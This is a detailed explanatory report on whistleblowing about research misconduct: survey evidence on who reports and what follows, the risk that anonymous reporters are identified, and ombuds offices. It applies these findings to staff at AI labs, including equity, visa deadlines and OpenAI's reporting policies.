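Horbach and colleagues sent their 2017 survey to the academic staff of eight European universities, about 20,800 people. Of the 1,126 who took part, 194 described a case of misconduct they had witnessed or heard about, and what they did about it.

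| Position | Reported the case | Saw a constructive change |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 67% | 34% |
| Associate professors | 37% | 23% |
| Postdocs | 35% | 22% |
| PhD students and teaching assistants | 39% | 17% |

Full professors reported more often than other ranks, while associate professors reported about as rarely as PhD students. Among permanent staff, 59 per cent reported the case, against 31 per cent of temporary staff. The effects of rank and contract are hard to separate, since PhD students and postdocs are nearly always temporary. Respondents reported 11 of 13 cases of fabrication but only a third of authorship disputes. If junior staff mostly see authorship disputes, part of the gap between junior and senior staff comes from the type of case rather than from dependence. Some of the groups are small, with only about 24 postdocs, and Horbach and colleagues offer the percentages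 as patterns for others to test.

About a third of postdocs and PhD students just talked to colleagues, compared with 7 per cent of professors. One PhD student consulted a professor, who insisted on keeping the case from the ethics officer.

Only permanent staff described negative outcomes, and only 7 per cent of them did. Horbach and colleagues conclude that the consequences temporary staff fear hardly ever seem to happen. But only about 27 temporary staff had reported anything, which is too few to support that conclusion. Even if one in ten such people came to harm, a group of 27 would include no one harmed about 6 per cent of the time. Like the surveys of US federal employees, this one missed most people who had lost their posts.

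Vie (2020), in *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?*, analysed the same survey and found much more harm. In 27 of the 148 cases Vie kept, someone made a formal report and the accused seemed to face no consequences. Eighteen of these ended badly for somebody involved in the reporting. The two analyses probably differ because Horbach and colleagues classified how each case turned out, while Vie also looked for harm and threats to the people who had tried to stop the misconduct. The survey's response rate was 5.4 per cent, so neither analysis gives a reliable rate of harm.

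Vie's analysis is more useful on why people stay silent. Respondents took no action in 24 cases, in 12 of them because they feared the personal consequences. One PhD student feared being unable to finish the degree and wrote that "there is no going against my boss", whom the university had protected through earlier lawsuits. Of all survey respondents, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that they would be protected as whistleblowers. Vie argues that universities should not make reporting compulsory until they can make it safe and effective.

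Instead of reporting formally, some of Vie's respondents confronted the colleague themselves or passed the case to someone in a stronger position. By Vie's count, formal reports succeeded more often, with 25 clear successes out of 79, compared with 5 out of 45 for attempts by other means. People may have reported formally when their evidence was strongest, so the channel may not explain the difference. A lab could combine the two approaches by letting a senior colleague make a formal report on a junior person's behalf.

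In the 2011 interviews with integrity officers, 71 per cent of whistleblowers held higher-status posts, while six of the 11 people who considered reporting and held back were junior. Greene and colleagues also found that junior people accusing someone senior made up a fifth of the whistleblowers whose status was known, but four of the ten who held back. The group of 11 is so small that juniors would no longer be a majority if one of the six had been a professor. Those 11 cases also came from officers who had never met an actual whistleblower, so their universities may be unusual.

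ORI officials told Science that graduate students and postdocs bring an estimated third to a half of misconduct cases in basic research, but this group made up only 18 per cent of the whistleblowers the officers described. The two figures cover different sets of cases, and neither rules out that junior staff report less than they see. Junior researchers do most of the experiments, so they have the most chances to notice that something is wrong.

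Even scientists with prestigious fellowships hesitate to report misconduct. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, a survey of US National Science Foundation fellows, fewer than one in three said they would report it, and more than half were unsure whether they would do anything. According to the paper, peers review articles and grant applications anonymously. A whistleblower who moves to another university can therefore still depend on reviews by friends of the accused, without knowing who the reviewers are.

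### Who should have to move

Universities often protect whistleblowers by moving them to another laboratory. Lauran Qualkenbush, the research integrity officer at Northwestern University, has moved whistleblowers before telling the accused about the inquiry, according to RealClearInvestigations. She has also arranged references for them from professors who had no part in the misconduct. Qualkenbush says a student can't accuse the head of a laboratory "and go back to work in the lab the next day". This is her own account, and it includes no figures on what happened to the people she moved.

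If the accused hears of the complaint before the student moves, the student may spend weeks working beside someone who suspects them and still controls their project. Moving first gives the student a desk, a salary and a new supervisor before the accused has reason to be angry. But the accused may guess who complained when a student leaves just before the notice arrives. The new supervisor needs some explanation too, so one more person learns that something is wrong.

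A student who moves can also lose a project, or access to samples and equipment. Moving the accused instead would avoid this, but nobody has found them guilty yet, and removing the head of a laboratory can leave the group without money or direction. A university can often avoid moving either person. Another professor could take over the student's supervision, funding decisions and references while the accused continues to run the laboratory. This suits a student who can work fairly independently, but not one who needs the accused's help at the bench every day. That student should be able to choose a move, and the university should pay for the lost time.

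One Northwestern graduate student waited a year, until the PhD was awarded, to report suspected misconduct. Waiting was sensible for the student, but it allowed another year in which the suspected misconduct could spread into papers and grant applications. A university that guaranteed students could finish their degrees elsewhere might have learned of the problem a year earlier.

### Equity, visas and computing power at AI labs

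AI labs rarely control whether their staff earn a degree, and experienced engineers can usually find a new job faster than a seventh-year PhD student can find a new supervisor. But most of the other forms of dependence have close equivalents at these labs.

| What the whistleblower needs | In a university laboratory | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salary from the accused's grant | Salary and unvested equity |
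| Reputation | References and joint papers | References from people at a handful of companies |
| The right to stay | A visa through the university | A visa through the company |
| The means to work | Samples, data and equipment | Computing power, models and code |
| A group to work in | The laboratory may close | The lab may cancel the project or break up the team |

Equity is the largest difference. AI labs pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that vest, meaning staff earn them gradually by staying. As Transformer points out, most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could then lose large future payouts.

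Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer receives $1.2 million in equity that vests evenly over four years. After one year, $900,000 has yet to vest. If reporting a concern then raises the chance of losing the job soon afterwards by ten percentage points, it costs the engineer $90,000 on average. That loss is the same whether the engineer is dismissed because a manager wants revenge or because the lab has good reasons to cancel the project.

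OpenAI's exit agreements went further, because they put at risk equity that people had already earned. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that the promise existed, or risk losing their vested equity. This was the promise Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

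If Altman was right that OpenAI had never used the clause, a survey of equity taken from whistleblowers would have found none. The clause could still have kept people quiet, because anyone who signed had promised not to criticise the company. The settlement did not change how unvested equity was treated, so a current employee who reports a concern and then loses their job still loses whatever has not vested.

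For staff from abroad, the deadline that follows losing a job may matter more than the lost pay. Someone on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country. An engineer with a family and an unfinished application for permanent residence might decide not to report a concern that a colleague with a US passport would raise immediately. A lab that judged how much employees depend on it only by their pay and seniority would miss this difference.

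Even tenured scientists can depend on others for access to equipment. Stefan Franzen, a tenured chemist at North Carolina State University who reported problems in a colleague's paper, told RealClearInvestigations that the directors of research centres made it hard for him to use their instruments. At an AI lab, a researcher who loses access to computing power may be unable to test the model they are worried about. They usually can't continue the work elsewhere, because the model and the code belong to the company.

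### What to promise before anyone reports

The Wisconsin students spent weeks deciding whether to report, without knowing whether they would still be paid if they did. Goldman reassured them only after they had reported. A lab should therefore publish in advance what it promises people who report misconduct, so that a worried engineer can read it without telling anyone why.

The help should begin when someone reports a concern in good faith. It should not depend on the result of the investigation, which may take years, or on proof of retaliation, since the worst losses at Wisconsin did not require retaliation. The lab could promise to continue the person's pay and equity for a fixed period if their job disappears, and to move decisions about their rating, projects and computing power to a manager outside the dispute. Someone outside the dispute could also write their references. For staff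 on visas, the lab could pay for independent immigration advice and, where the law allows, keep them employed while they look for another sponsor.

In the invented example, a promise of 12 more months of vesting would give a dismissed engineer $300,000 of the $900,000, and reporting would still cost the engineer $60,000 on average. Letting all the equity vest would remove that cost, but it would also give anyone expecting to be dismissed a strong reason to file a report first. The lab could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer refuse the extra equity if records show that the lab had decided on the dismissal before the report.

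The promises should also cover colleagues who did not report. At Wisconsin all six students lost their supervisor, and would have even if only one had complained. If a lab protects only the whistleblower, the rest of the team has reason to resent the report, and accepting help reveals who made it. An engineer who reported can accept help without being identified if the lab offers a new manager and time to start another project to everyone whose work depended on the accused.

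## Confidentiality, anonymity and the risk of being identified

A report is confidential if its recipient knows who made it and limits who else learns, and anonymous if the recipient does not know who made it. In either case, people may still be able to work out who the whistleblower is from the report's content or timing, or from what they already know about those involved.

A postdoc who signs an email to the research integrity officer and asks for discretion has made a confidential report. If the postdoc writes from a throwaway account under an invented name, the report is anonymous, even if the postdoc and the officer exchange messages for months. An outside hotline that takes an engineer's name and withholds it from the lab receives a confidential report, while the lab receives an anonymous one. But if the engineer describes a private conversation with a manager, the manager will know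 at once who reported it, whether the report was confidential or anonymous.

Anonymity makes reporting safer, because a manager can't easily punish someone without knowing who it is, but it also makes the report harder to investigate. The Office of Research Integrity's *Responsible Whistleblowing* points out that whistleblowers may have unique knowledge that investigators need to judge the answers of the accused. If the accused blames missing data on a broken instrument, the whistleblower may be the only person who remembers that it was working that day. The inspector general of the Denali Commission, a small federal agency, warns in *File A Confidential Complaint* that the office can't get further evidence or the names of witnesses from an anonymous complainant, or tell that person what it has done. Even people who give their names can hamper a case by restricting how investigators use them.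 The health department's inspector general, HHS-OIG, reserves the right to close an investigation if a lack of consent or cooperation prevents a thorough review.

Anonymous whistleblowers are also harder to protect. Guidance for people complaining to US inspectors general, *Do I need to disclose my identity?*, warns that complete anonymity makes a retaliation claim difficult. A manager accused of retaliation can reply that they did not know who made the report.

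### How universities treat anonymous allegations

Most scientists who report misconduct to their university give their names. Greene and colleagues interviewed integrity officers, 77 of whom described the most recent whistleblower they had dealt with. Ninety-one per cent said this person had identified themselves at first contact, and six officers (8 per cent) said the person had stayed anonymous. Of the 11 people who considered reporting but did not, two were anonymous. These figures exclude anyone who never contacted an officer for fear of being identified. In a small laboratory, a postdoc may also see little point in withholding a name that the accused will guess.

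Named whistleblowers rely on confidentiality, which the federal rule protects only in part. According to Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024), universities must disclose a whistleblower's identity only to people who need to know it, but this applies only "to the extent possible" and only until they make their final determination. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) explains that the department set that end point because some institutions were keeping information confidential for longer than necessary. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Institutional Assessments* (2025) lists the whistleblower's name and job title among the details a university may record when it first assesses an allegation. The university must keep that record for seven years after the case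 ends, and the office can ask for it. Some whistleblowers break confidentiality themselves, and about a third of the officers whom Greene and colleagues asked had dealt with one who did.

An anonymous allegation goes through the same assessment as a signed one, and none of the criteria for opening an inquiry requires a name. But the officer can informally interview a whistleblower who gives a name, and should avoid contacting the accused at this stage, so an anonymous allegation has to contain enough detail to lead the officer to evidence.

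Few anonymous allegations made to the U.S. Office of Research Integrity (ORI) in the 1990s became formal cases. Price (1998), in *Anonymity and Pseudonymity in Whistleblowing to the U.S. Office of Research Integrity*, counted 986 allegations that reached ORI by letter or telephone between 1993 and 1997, of which 82 (8 per cent) were anonymous. Fifty-seven of the 82 fell outside ORI's definition of misconduct or its jurisdiction, and would have done so even if the accusers had given their names. Of the other 25, three became formal cases and 22 lacked documentation or gave ORI no evidence that warranted further review.

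Between 1989 and 1997, ORI and its predecessor opened 13 formal cases that began with anonymous allegations, and one ended in a finding of misconduct. In that case, an anonymous reviewer of a grant application noticed that a professor had copied from a published paper, and investigators could compare the two texts without knowing who the reviewer was. In another case, an anonymous letter writer alleged that a drug study had admitted people who did not meet its criteria. The university found that the funding agency had approved a change to the criteria. A short conversation with the writer might have cleared up the matter. In a third case, which involved alleged conflicts of interest at a college, the president appealed in the local press for the complainants to testify, but none came forward.

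About a quarter of the cases that known whistleblowers started between 1989 and 1993 ended in a finding of misconduct. At that rate, 13 anonymous cases would produce one finding or none about one time in eight, so the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Six of the 13 also date from 1989, when ORI's predecessor opened several cases that ORI would have turned away. Price concluded that ORI and the universities took anonymous allegations as seriously as signed ones, though he worked for ORI.

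### Anonymous critics on PubPeer

Scientists can also criticise published papers anonymously on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss research. The publisher Frontiers says in *Whistleblowing in the academic community* (2026) that a PubPeer comment on one of its articles automatically alerts its integrity team, which makes an initial assessment. In one case Frontiers describes, independent researchers flagged anomalies on PubPeer in papers by a prominent Alzheimer's and Parkinson's researcher, and a formal investigation then confirmed widespread misconduct. Frontiers credits whistleblowers in retraction notices if they agree, so a critic can stay anonymous while a case is open and take credit later.

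Fazlul Sarkar, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University, made the main attempt to unmask PubPeer's users when he sued commenters who he said had cost him a job offer. In March 2015 a judge ordered PubPeer to identify one of them but let it protect the rest. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 2016 and ruled that Sarkar could not unmask anyone, although his defamation claim could continue. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented PubPeer, the court reasoned that an opinion based on disclosed facts can't be defamatory. By then Sarkar had retracted 18 papers, and a Wayne State investigation had concluded that he should retract more than 40, according to Retraction Watch's *PubPeer wins appeal of court ruling to unmask commenters* (2016).

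PubPeer relied on more than the courts to protect its commenters' anonymity. Grant reports in *PubPeer Has (Probably) Stopped Collecting Anonymous Commenters' IP Addresses* that the site decided to stop recording anonymous users' IP addresses after Sarkar's lawyer wrote to it in October 2014. Its co-founder Brandon Stell said that if another subpoena came, "we have nothing to give away".

People who criticize papers on PubPeer have two advantages that an engineer inside an AI lab usually lacks. Anyone can check a duplicated image in a published paper, so nobody has to trust the person who pointed it out. That person is also hard to identify, because thousands of readers could have written the comment, whereas perhaps a dozen people know that a lab skipped a safety test.

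### How often hotline reports prove correct

Employees outside science report anonymously far more often. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55 per cent were anonymous. Safecall (2026), which also runs reporting lines, gives 56 per cent. Organisations using NAVEX's systems wholly or partly substantiated a median of 34 per cent of anonymous reports and 50 per cent of named ones. NAVEX sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses, so it has an interest in showing that anonymous reports are useful.

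Anonymity may not cause the whole gap. Organisations substantiated 60 per cent of reports made outside the website and telephone hotline. These were generally made in person, and almost none were anonymous. Web reports were anonymous more often than telephone reports (71 per cent against 50 per cent), yet organisations substantiated a larger share of them (39 per cent against 33 per cent). The subject of the report matters too. Of reports about data privacy, only 8 per cent were anonymous and 74 per cent were substantiated, compared with 40 per cent and 32 per cent of reports about discrimination. Privacy breaches may be easier to substantiate because they usually leave a record, while discrimination often depends on someone's motive.

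However, NAVEX's substantiation rates leave out reports that organisations closed for "insufficient information", which probably raises the rate for anonymous reports more than for named ones. If an organisation closed 20 per cent of anonymous reports for that reason but only 5 per cent of named ones, it would substantiate about 27 per cent of all anonymous reports and 48 per cent of all named ones, and the gap would grow from 16 percentage points to about 20. At the median organisation, only 31 per cent of anonymous whistleblowers returned to the system after reporting, so investigators who posted questions for the others got no answer.

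Investigators might believe anonymous reports less, but a retracted 2010 paper that suggested this is no basis for designing a reporting channel. The paper, which received some press coverage, was about audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), the journal retracted it because co-author James Hunton, whom a university had found to have fabricated data in two other studies, did not provide evidence that the data were valid.

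### Twelve people and one skipped evaluation

Suppose twelve people at an AI lab know that their team skipped a safety evaluation. Four of them objected in meetings, and one of the four then wrote a memo about it. The next day the lab receives an anonymous report. A manager who knew only that the author was one of the twelve would have a one in twelve chance of guessing who it was.

But the manager knows who objected. Suppose, to use invented weights, that the manager thinks someone who objected in a meeting is five times as likely to have made the report as someone who stayed silent, and that the memo writer is ten times as likely. The eight silent colleagues then count for 8, the three other objectors for 15 and the memo writer for 10, which makes 33. The manager would therefore put the chance that the memo writer made the report at 10 in 33, or 30 per cent, and the chance that one of the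 four objectors did at 76 per cent.

| What the manager knows | Memo writer | Each other objector | Each silent colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the twelve reported | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| The report includes a detail that only the four objectors knew | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 48 more people learned of the skipped evaluation before the report | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| The report could concern any of five evaluations, each with a similar group of twelve | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |

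A single detail in a report can rule out eight people as its possible source, but that detail may also be what makes the report credible. Each answer to an investigator's question can rule out more people. Waiting to report protects the source only if more people learn the detail in the meantime, for example because the lab circulates a list of completed tests, and the lab might release the model during those weeks.

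Pooling protects the whistleblower without that delay. The lab could review five evaluations at once, so that the manager who skipped a test can't tell which one prompted the review. The manager may still guess, but if the lab does such reviews routinely, the manager can't be sure that anyone has reported anything.

If three of the twelve report together and say so, the chance that any given one of the twelve was involved rises, on average, from one in twelve to one in four. Each of the three also has to trust the other two to keep the secret. But three people can support each other's accounts, and a manager would find it harder to explain dismissing three people than one. If the four objectors expect the manager to suspect them anyway, they lose little secrecy by reporting together.

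Anonymity can also move the harm to colleagues. In the earlier equity example, reporting a concern cost an engineer $90,000 on average. If all twelve engineers hold the same equity and the manager acts against each in proportion to how strongly he suspects them, the memo writer loses about $27,000, each other objector about $14,000 and each silent colleague about $2,700, regardless of who made the report. A manager who is unsure may do nothing, which would reduce the total.

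### Recognising a writer's style

A manager could also use a language model to compare the report with the twelve people's past messages and pick the most likely author. AI labs have capable models and years of their employees' writing, so they could do this more easily than most employers.

A style comparison too weak to identify the reporter in a whole company could still expose them in a group this small. Suppose the report's style is five times as likely if the memo writer wrote it as if anyone else did. The memo writer's weight then rises from 10 to 50, and the chance that they wrote the report rises from 30 to 68 per cent. For one of 3,000 employees, with no other evidence, the same result would raise the chance only from 0.03 to 0.17 per cent.

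Software that compares writing styles could also expose the wrong person. If everyone on a team had read a colleague's memo, one of them might repeat its phrases in an anonymous report, and the software would point to the memo's writer. Whistleblowers can reduce the risk by writing short factual statements, with dates and file names but no argument. They should not ask the lab's own model to disguise their style if the company can read the logs. An outside reporting service could instead restate the report in its own words and let the whistleblower check the result before the lab sees it.

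### When an anonymous whistleblower is found out

*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* summarises a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Those who reported anonymously and were later identified may have been more likely to face retaliation than those who reported openly. Marcia Miceli, a management professor at Ohio State University and co-author of the study, suggested that managers may see anonymous whistleblowers as cowardly traitors and resent them for not letting the company respond first.

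The evidence for this is thin. About 8 per cent of the auditors, roughly 39 people, said they had suffered retaliation, and those who had first reported anonymously can only be some of them. Retaliation was also more likely when the wrongdoing harmed the public or when stopping it would hurt the company's performance. Auditors may have chosen anonymity in those cases because they saw the danger. If so, the anonymity did not cause the retaliation. Still, a whistleblower should ask what will happen if their identity becomes known, and a lab should be able to tell them.

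### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI promises in its policy that if someone reports anonymously through its Integrity Line, "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata here means information such as the sender's internet address. Investigators can use the line to ask for more details or a meeting, and the whistleblower can refuse. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

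The promise about metadata is useful, but it covers only what OpenAI can access. The policy does not specify what data the reporting service stores, how long it keeps the data, or what it would do if a court demanded them. Other records could also identify someone, such as the browsing history on a work laptop or the author's name in an attached document. One of the policy's links to the reporting line is an internal shortcut. If OpenAI records who uses such shortcuts, it could see who opened the reporting page shortly before a report arrived. Staff can avoid most of these risks by using a personal device on a network the company does not run.

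None of this would help the memo writer, who could be identified from the content of the report. OpenAI shares a whistleblower's information only with a limited number of people who need to know. For an AI safety concern, those people include "relevant subject matter experts". The experts on a skipped evaluation may well be among the twelve people who knew about it, and an expert who has read the memo could recognise the report immediately.

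OpenAI's terms for staff in the European Union better protect whistleblowers from being identified. Unless the whistleblower explicitly consents or the law requires it, the company will not give anyone beyond authorised personnel information that could directly or indirectly reveal who the whistleblower is. OpenAI does not make this commitment in its main policy, so an engineer in San Francisco does not have the same assurance. The terms for Korea are less protective. OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone there who reports workplace or sexual harassment, though it promises to keep that information confidential.

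### Promises a lab can keep

California requires the largest AI labs to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A lab can't promise that colleagues won't guess who used it, but it can promise not to collect identifying data. It could choose a reporting service that doesn't record internet addresses, and pay an outside security firm to check this and publish the result. Not collecting the data, as PubPeer does, is safer than promising not to look at it, because data that was never collected can't be leaked or subpoenaed.

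A lab can also forbid anyone to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower, whether by searching network records, comparing writing styles or questioning the team about who complained. It should treat even a failed attempt as misconduct. If the lab needs exceptions, for example to respond to a threat of violence, it should publish them and require someone outside the whistleblower's chain of command to approve each use.

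OpenAI's European commitment could apply to staff everywhere. Before sending a report to experts, the compliance team would show the whistleblower the version it planned to share. Since most anonymous whistleblowers never return to the system, the form should ask for their instructions at the start. They could allow the lab to share the full report, ask it to remove details that point to them, or ask it to hold the report until they reply. Someone worried about an imminent release might accept a higher risk of being identified than someone reporting an old expense claim.

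Protection from retaliation should cover anyone a manager suspects of reporting, including people who did not report. OpenAI's definition of retaliation may leave those people out. If a manager mistakenly blames an employee for a colleague's report and punishes them out of anger, the employee has not used any right under the policy, and the manager may not have meant to discourage anyone from reporting. OpenAI could close this gap by also banning action against a person because someone believes they reported.

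An anonymous whistleblower should also be able to claim protection later. The reporting service could issue a private code that proves who made the report and when. The code would not prove that the manager knew who made it, so investigators would still have to look for signs that the manager suspected the whistleblower, such as messages speculating about who had complained.

The form could also help people decide whether to give their names by asking how many others know about the problem and whether the whistleblower has already objected to it. In the example, a silent colleague has a 3 per cent chance of being the manager's suspect and has good reason to stay anonymous. The memo writer already has a 30 per cent chance, and might do better to make a confidential report, perhaps after talking to a confidential adviser. The lab could then put the memo writer under another manager before asking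 questions.

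## Ombuds offices and confidential advisers

An ombuds is a confidential, impartial and informal adviser who works outside the chain of command and does not decide cases. The engineer who wrote the memo about the skipped evaluation could ask an ombuds how the lab handles reports, how reporting might harm them and whether to sign. Except in an emergency, the ombuds would not start a case or tell anyone about the conversation without the engineer's permission.

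The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) lists the profession's four standards beside proposed changes. Independence means that the ombuds reports to the highest authority possible and controls the office's staff and budget. Impartiality means that the ombuds has no stake in the outcome and takes nobody's side, including the visitor's. Informality means that the ombuds does not make policy, take part in discipline or run formal investigations. Confidentiality covers who visits and what they say, and the ombuds keeps no permanent record of either. In July 2026, the association was still collecting members' comments on a final draft of the changes.

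The title alone is little evidence that someone is an ombuds in this sense. Parliamentary ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against government departments, are not, and neither are compliance officers who promise to be discreet. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), which urges US states to adopt a model law on ombuds, warns that a compliance officer could hardly be independent enough, because the job involves receiving formal complaints and acting on them. A professor can serve as an ombuds part-time, but must make clear to people whether they are talking to the ombuds or the professor.

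| Who hears the concern | Does it count as a report? | What they do next | Whose interests they serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research integrity officer | Yes, once it is specific | Assess it and run the process | The institution's |
| Compliance team | Yes | Investigate it or pass it on | The company's |
| Hotline | Yes | Pass it to the company | The company's |
| The whistleblower's own lawyer | No | Advise and speak for the client | The client's |
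| Ombuds | No | Explain the options, and raise the matter if the visitor agrees or can stay unidentified | Neither side's |

A conversation with an ombuds is not a report, so it does not officially notify the organisation of the problem. If an engineer tells only the ombuds and then misses a promotion, the lab can truthfully say that no manager knew of any concern. An ombuds should explain this at the first meeting and tell the engineer where to make a formal report.

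A lawyer can also keep secrets more reliably than an ombuds. US courts have sometimes excused ombuds from testifying, but the American Bar Association concedes that this protection can be difficult to win and that not every state's rules allow for it. A lab that promises not to question its ombuds therefore can't guarantee that a court won't. The association's model law would protect an ombuds's conversations and records by statute. The association and the ombuds profession have set up a joint taskforce to plan how to persuade states to adopt it, according to the International Ombuds Association (2026).

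### When an integrity officer hears the details

University integrity officers have much less freedom to keep quiet. When Greene and colleagues interviewed 102 of them, 93 per cent said they tell whistleblowers that officers must follow up any material information about misconduct. A postdoc who names a paper and describes the altered image may therefore start a case before deciding whether to make an allegation. Only a third of the whistleblowers the officers described were ready to make one at the first meeting.

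That first conversation often left out things a whistleblower would want to know. Sixty-one per cent of officers used no script, checklist or other memory aid, and 58 per cent discussed possible adverse consequences. Far more officers described the protection against retaliation (68 per cent) than the chance of suffering it (25 per cent). By the officers' recollection, only about seven of 77 whistleblowers asked about adverse consequences between the first contact and making an allegation, so officers cannot rely on whistleblowers to raise the subject.

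Only 32 per cent of officers explained that the institution's lawyer works first to protect the institution. A postdoc who does not know this might confide in the lawyer as if the lawyer represented them. Only 14 per cent worked under a policy of assigning whistleblowers an adviser, although some of the other universities may have had an ombuds whom people could find on their own. All these figures rely on officers' memories of their own conduct and are now 15 years old.

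About one officer in five had discouraged somebody from making an allegation, usually because the details did not fit the definition of research misconduct. This can be good advice, since it may save a postdoc months of strain over a complaint the university would have to reject. But the officer would also have to handle the case, which could give them a reason to discourage it. An ombuds does not investigate allegations and so does not have that incentive, though they may know less about what the definition covers.

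Greene and colleagues found that 70 per cent of officers did not invite people to describe their case as a hypothetical, and recommended that more do so. The postdoc might ask what would happen if somebody found the same image in two papers, labelled as different experiments. The officer could say whether that might be falsification, what evidence a committee would want and who would learn the whistleblower's name, but would have no paper or person to investigate.

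Even if the postdoc describes the case as a hypothetical, the officer in a small department may guess which laboratory is involved and then feel obliged to act. The officer also can't tell from a hypothetical whether the two images match. An ombuds can discuss the real evidence, or help the postdoc find an expert who can judge it.

Officers who used a script or another memory aid covered more topics, so Greene and colleagues also recommended a checklist. De Peuter and Storms point to one that covers the process and its likely length, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, and possible harm to the whistleblower. An AI lab could give its compliance team a similar checklist within a week, long before it could hire an ombuds.

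### Advisers in Germany and the Netherlands

Some countries have built confidential advice into their research integrity systems. The German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, requires the institutions it funds to appoint at least one independent ombudsperson. Researchers can take a question or suspicion to this person in confidence, or go to a national ombuds committee instead. But a German ombudsperson can pass a suspected case to the university's investigating committee, so the role only partly fits the International Ombuds Association's standards. A cautious researcher would ask when a case might be passed on before naming anyone.

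Dutch universities separate advice from investigation more sharply. A confidential adviser on research integrity helps people think through a suspicion, may try to mediate, and explains how to file a complaint. A separate committee investigates complaints.

De Peuter and Storms suggest that institutions appoint several experienced or retired researchers as confidential advisers, so that nobody has to confide in a member of their own research group. Retired researchers can deal with a powerful professor more easily because the professor no longer has any say over their grants or promotion. Advisers who are still employed need protection too. De Peuter and Storms note that the EU's whistleblowing directive extends its ban on retaliation to people who help a whistleblower in confidence.

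### Evidence that ombuds offices work

Most evidence about ombuds offices concerns how much people use them. Oregon State University's ombuds office recorded 5,740 visitors and 2,508 cases in its first ten years. These counts show that people wanted to talk to somebody, but they don't measure whether visitors were satisfied.

The Joint Inspection Unit (2025), which reviews how United Nations organisations are run, compared the number of cases ombuds handled with the much smaller number of formal challenges to management decisions. It concluded that ombuds were reducing costly litigation, but admitted that the caseloads were "not entirely comparable". Its figures for 2023 are less encouraging when divided by the number of staff.

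| Organisation | Staff | Ombuds cases or requests per 1,000 staff | Requests for formal review per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN funds and programmes | 30,418 | 19 | 2.7 |
| UN refugee agency | 16,021 | 40 | 5.6 |
| UN Secretariat | 36,757 | 55 | 10.9 |

The organisation with the most ombuds cases per head also had the most formal reviews. We might expect the opposite if ombuds were diverting disputes from the formal system. Ombuds probably do not cause these disputes. Some workplaces have more conflict, which sends more people to both the ombuds and formal review. With only three organisations, the table can't show whether ombuds help, and neither can the comparison the Joint Inspection Unit relied on.

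The unit reported in 2015 that organisations with no informal way to settle disputes received, on average, twice as many grievances a year as those with at least one. That comparison is more useful because it includes organisations without an ombuds. But fewer grievances could mean that people had solved their problems or given up on them.

Studies of university ombuds offices mostly rely on accounts from ombuds or their visitors. Harrison (2004), in *What is success in ombuds processes?*, studied the conflicts of 45 students who had used an ombuds at a large university to find what affected success. Since all 45 had seen the ombuds, the study can't show how they would have fared without one. Van Hoose (2021), in *Survey Results on Creating Academic Ombuds Offices*, analysed comments from 76 working ombuds. One theme was the need to make others aware of how cost-effective ombuds are. The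 University of Cape Town's *Evaluation of UCT Ombud Visitor Questionnaire* describes a better way to survey visitors, who sent their answers to the deputy chair of the university's council instead of to the ombuds they were judging. Even this method can miss later retaliation, since a visitor who was satisfied when surveyed may suffer it a year later.

None of this research compares whistleblowers who saw an ombuds with similar whistleblowers who did not, so it provides no good evidence that an ombuds reduces retaliation or gets misconduct corrected. The comparison would be hard to make because ombuds destroy their records and promise not to reveal who visited. A lab could instead ask whistleblowers themselves, by adding a question about advice to the pooled survey proposed earlier.

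An adviser can help only those who come forward, and research on Australian public servants suggests that many won't. Roberts, Brown and Olsen (2011) report in *Whistling While They Work* that half of whistleblowers sought support from colleagues and 44 per cent from family. Their employers' formal support units ranked twelfth as a source of help, although people who were treated badly used them more. Some whistleblowers feared that asking for specialised support would mark them out. These units were not ombuds offices, which may have an advantage because people can visit them for many reasons. Utah Valley University lists family responsibilities and suggestions for improving the campus among the topics its ombuds handles, alongside research misconduct and fear of retaliation, so a colleague who sees someone enter the office learns very little about why they went.

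### Settling serious cases quietly

Pappas (2021), who studied how university ombuds handle sexual misconduct complaints, describes a long dispute over informal justice. Critics of formal procedures find them slow and unresponsive, but others think that looking for common ground through informal ones can undermine people's legal rights and prevent a just outcome. An ombuds might help two people reach a settlement they both accept while the accused remains free to harm somebody else.

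In the Wisconsin case, Garett Padilla was content to drop the matter after his second talk with Elizabeth Goodwin. If an ombuds had arranged that talk, they could have counted it as a success. But if the other students had been satisfied too, the university might never have examined Goodwin's grant applications.

Institutions have their own reasons to prefer a quiet settlement. The International Ombuds Association's *Nuts and Bolts for Establishing a New Ombudsman Office* lists as one benefit of an ombuds that "negative publicity for the institution is avoided". A university could value that benefit most in the cases the public ought to hear about.

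Defenders can reply that using an ombuds is optional and that the formal route stays open. This is a good reply for visitors who would otherwise have told no one, since the institution loses nothing when they choose not to report. It doesn't cover people who arrive intending to report but agree to a private settlement instead.

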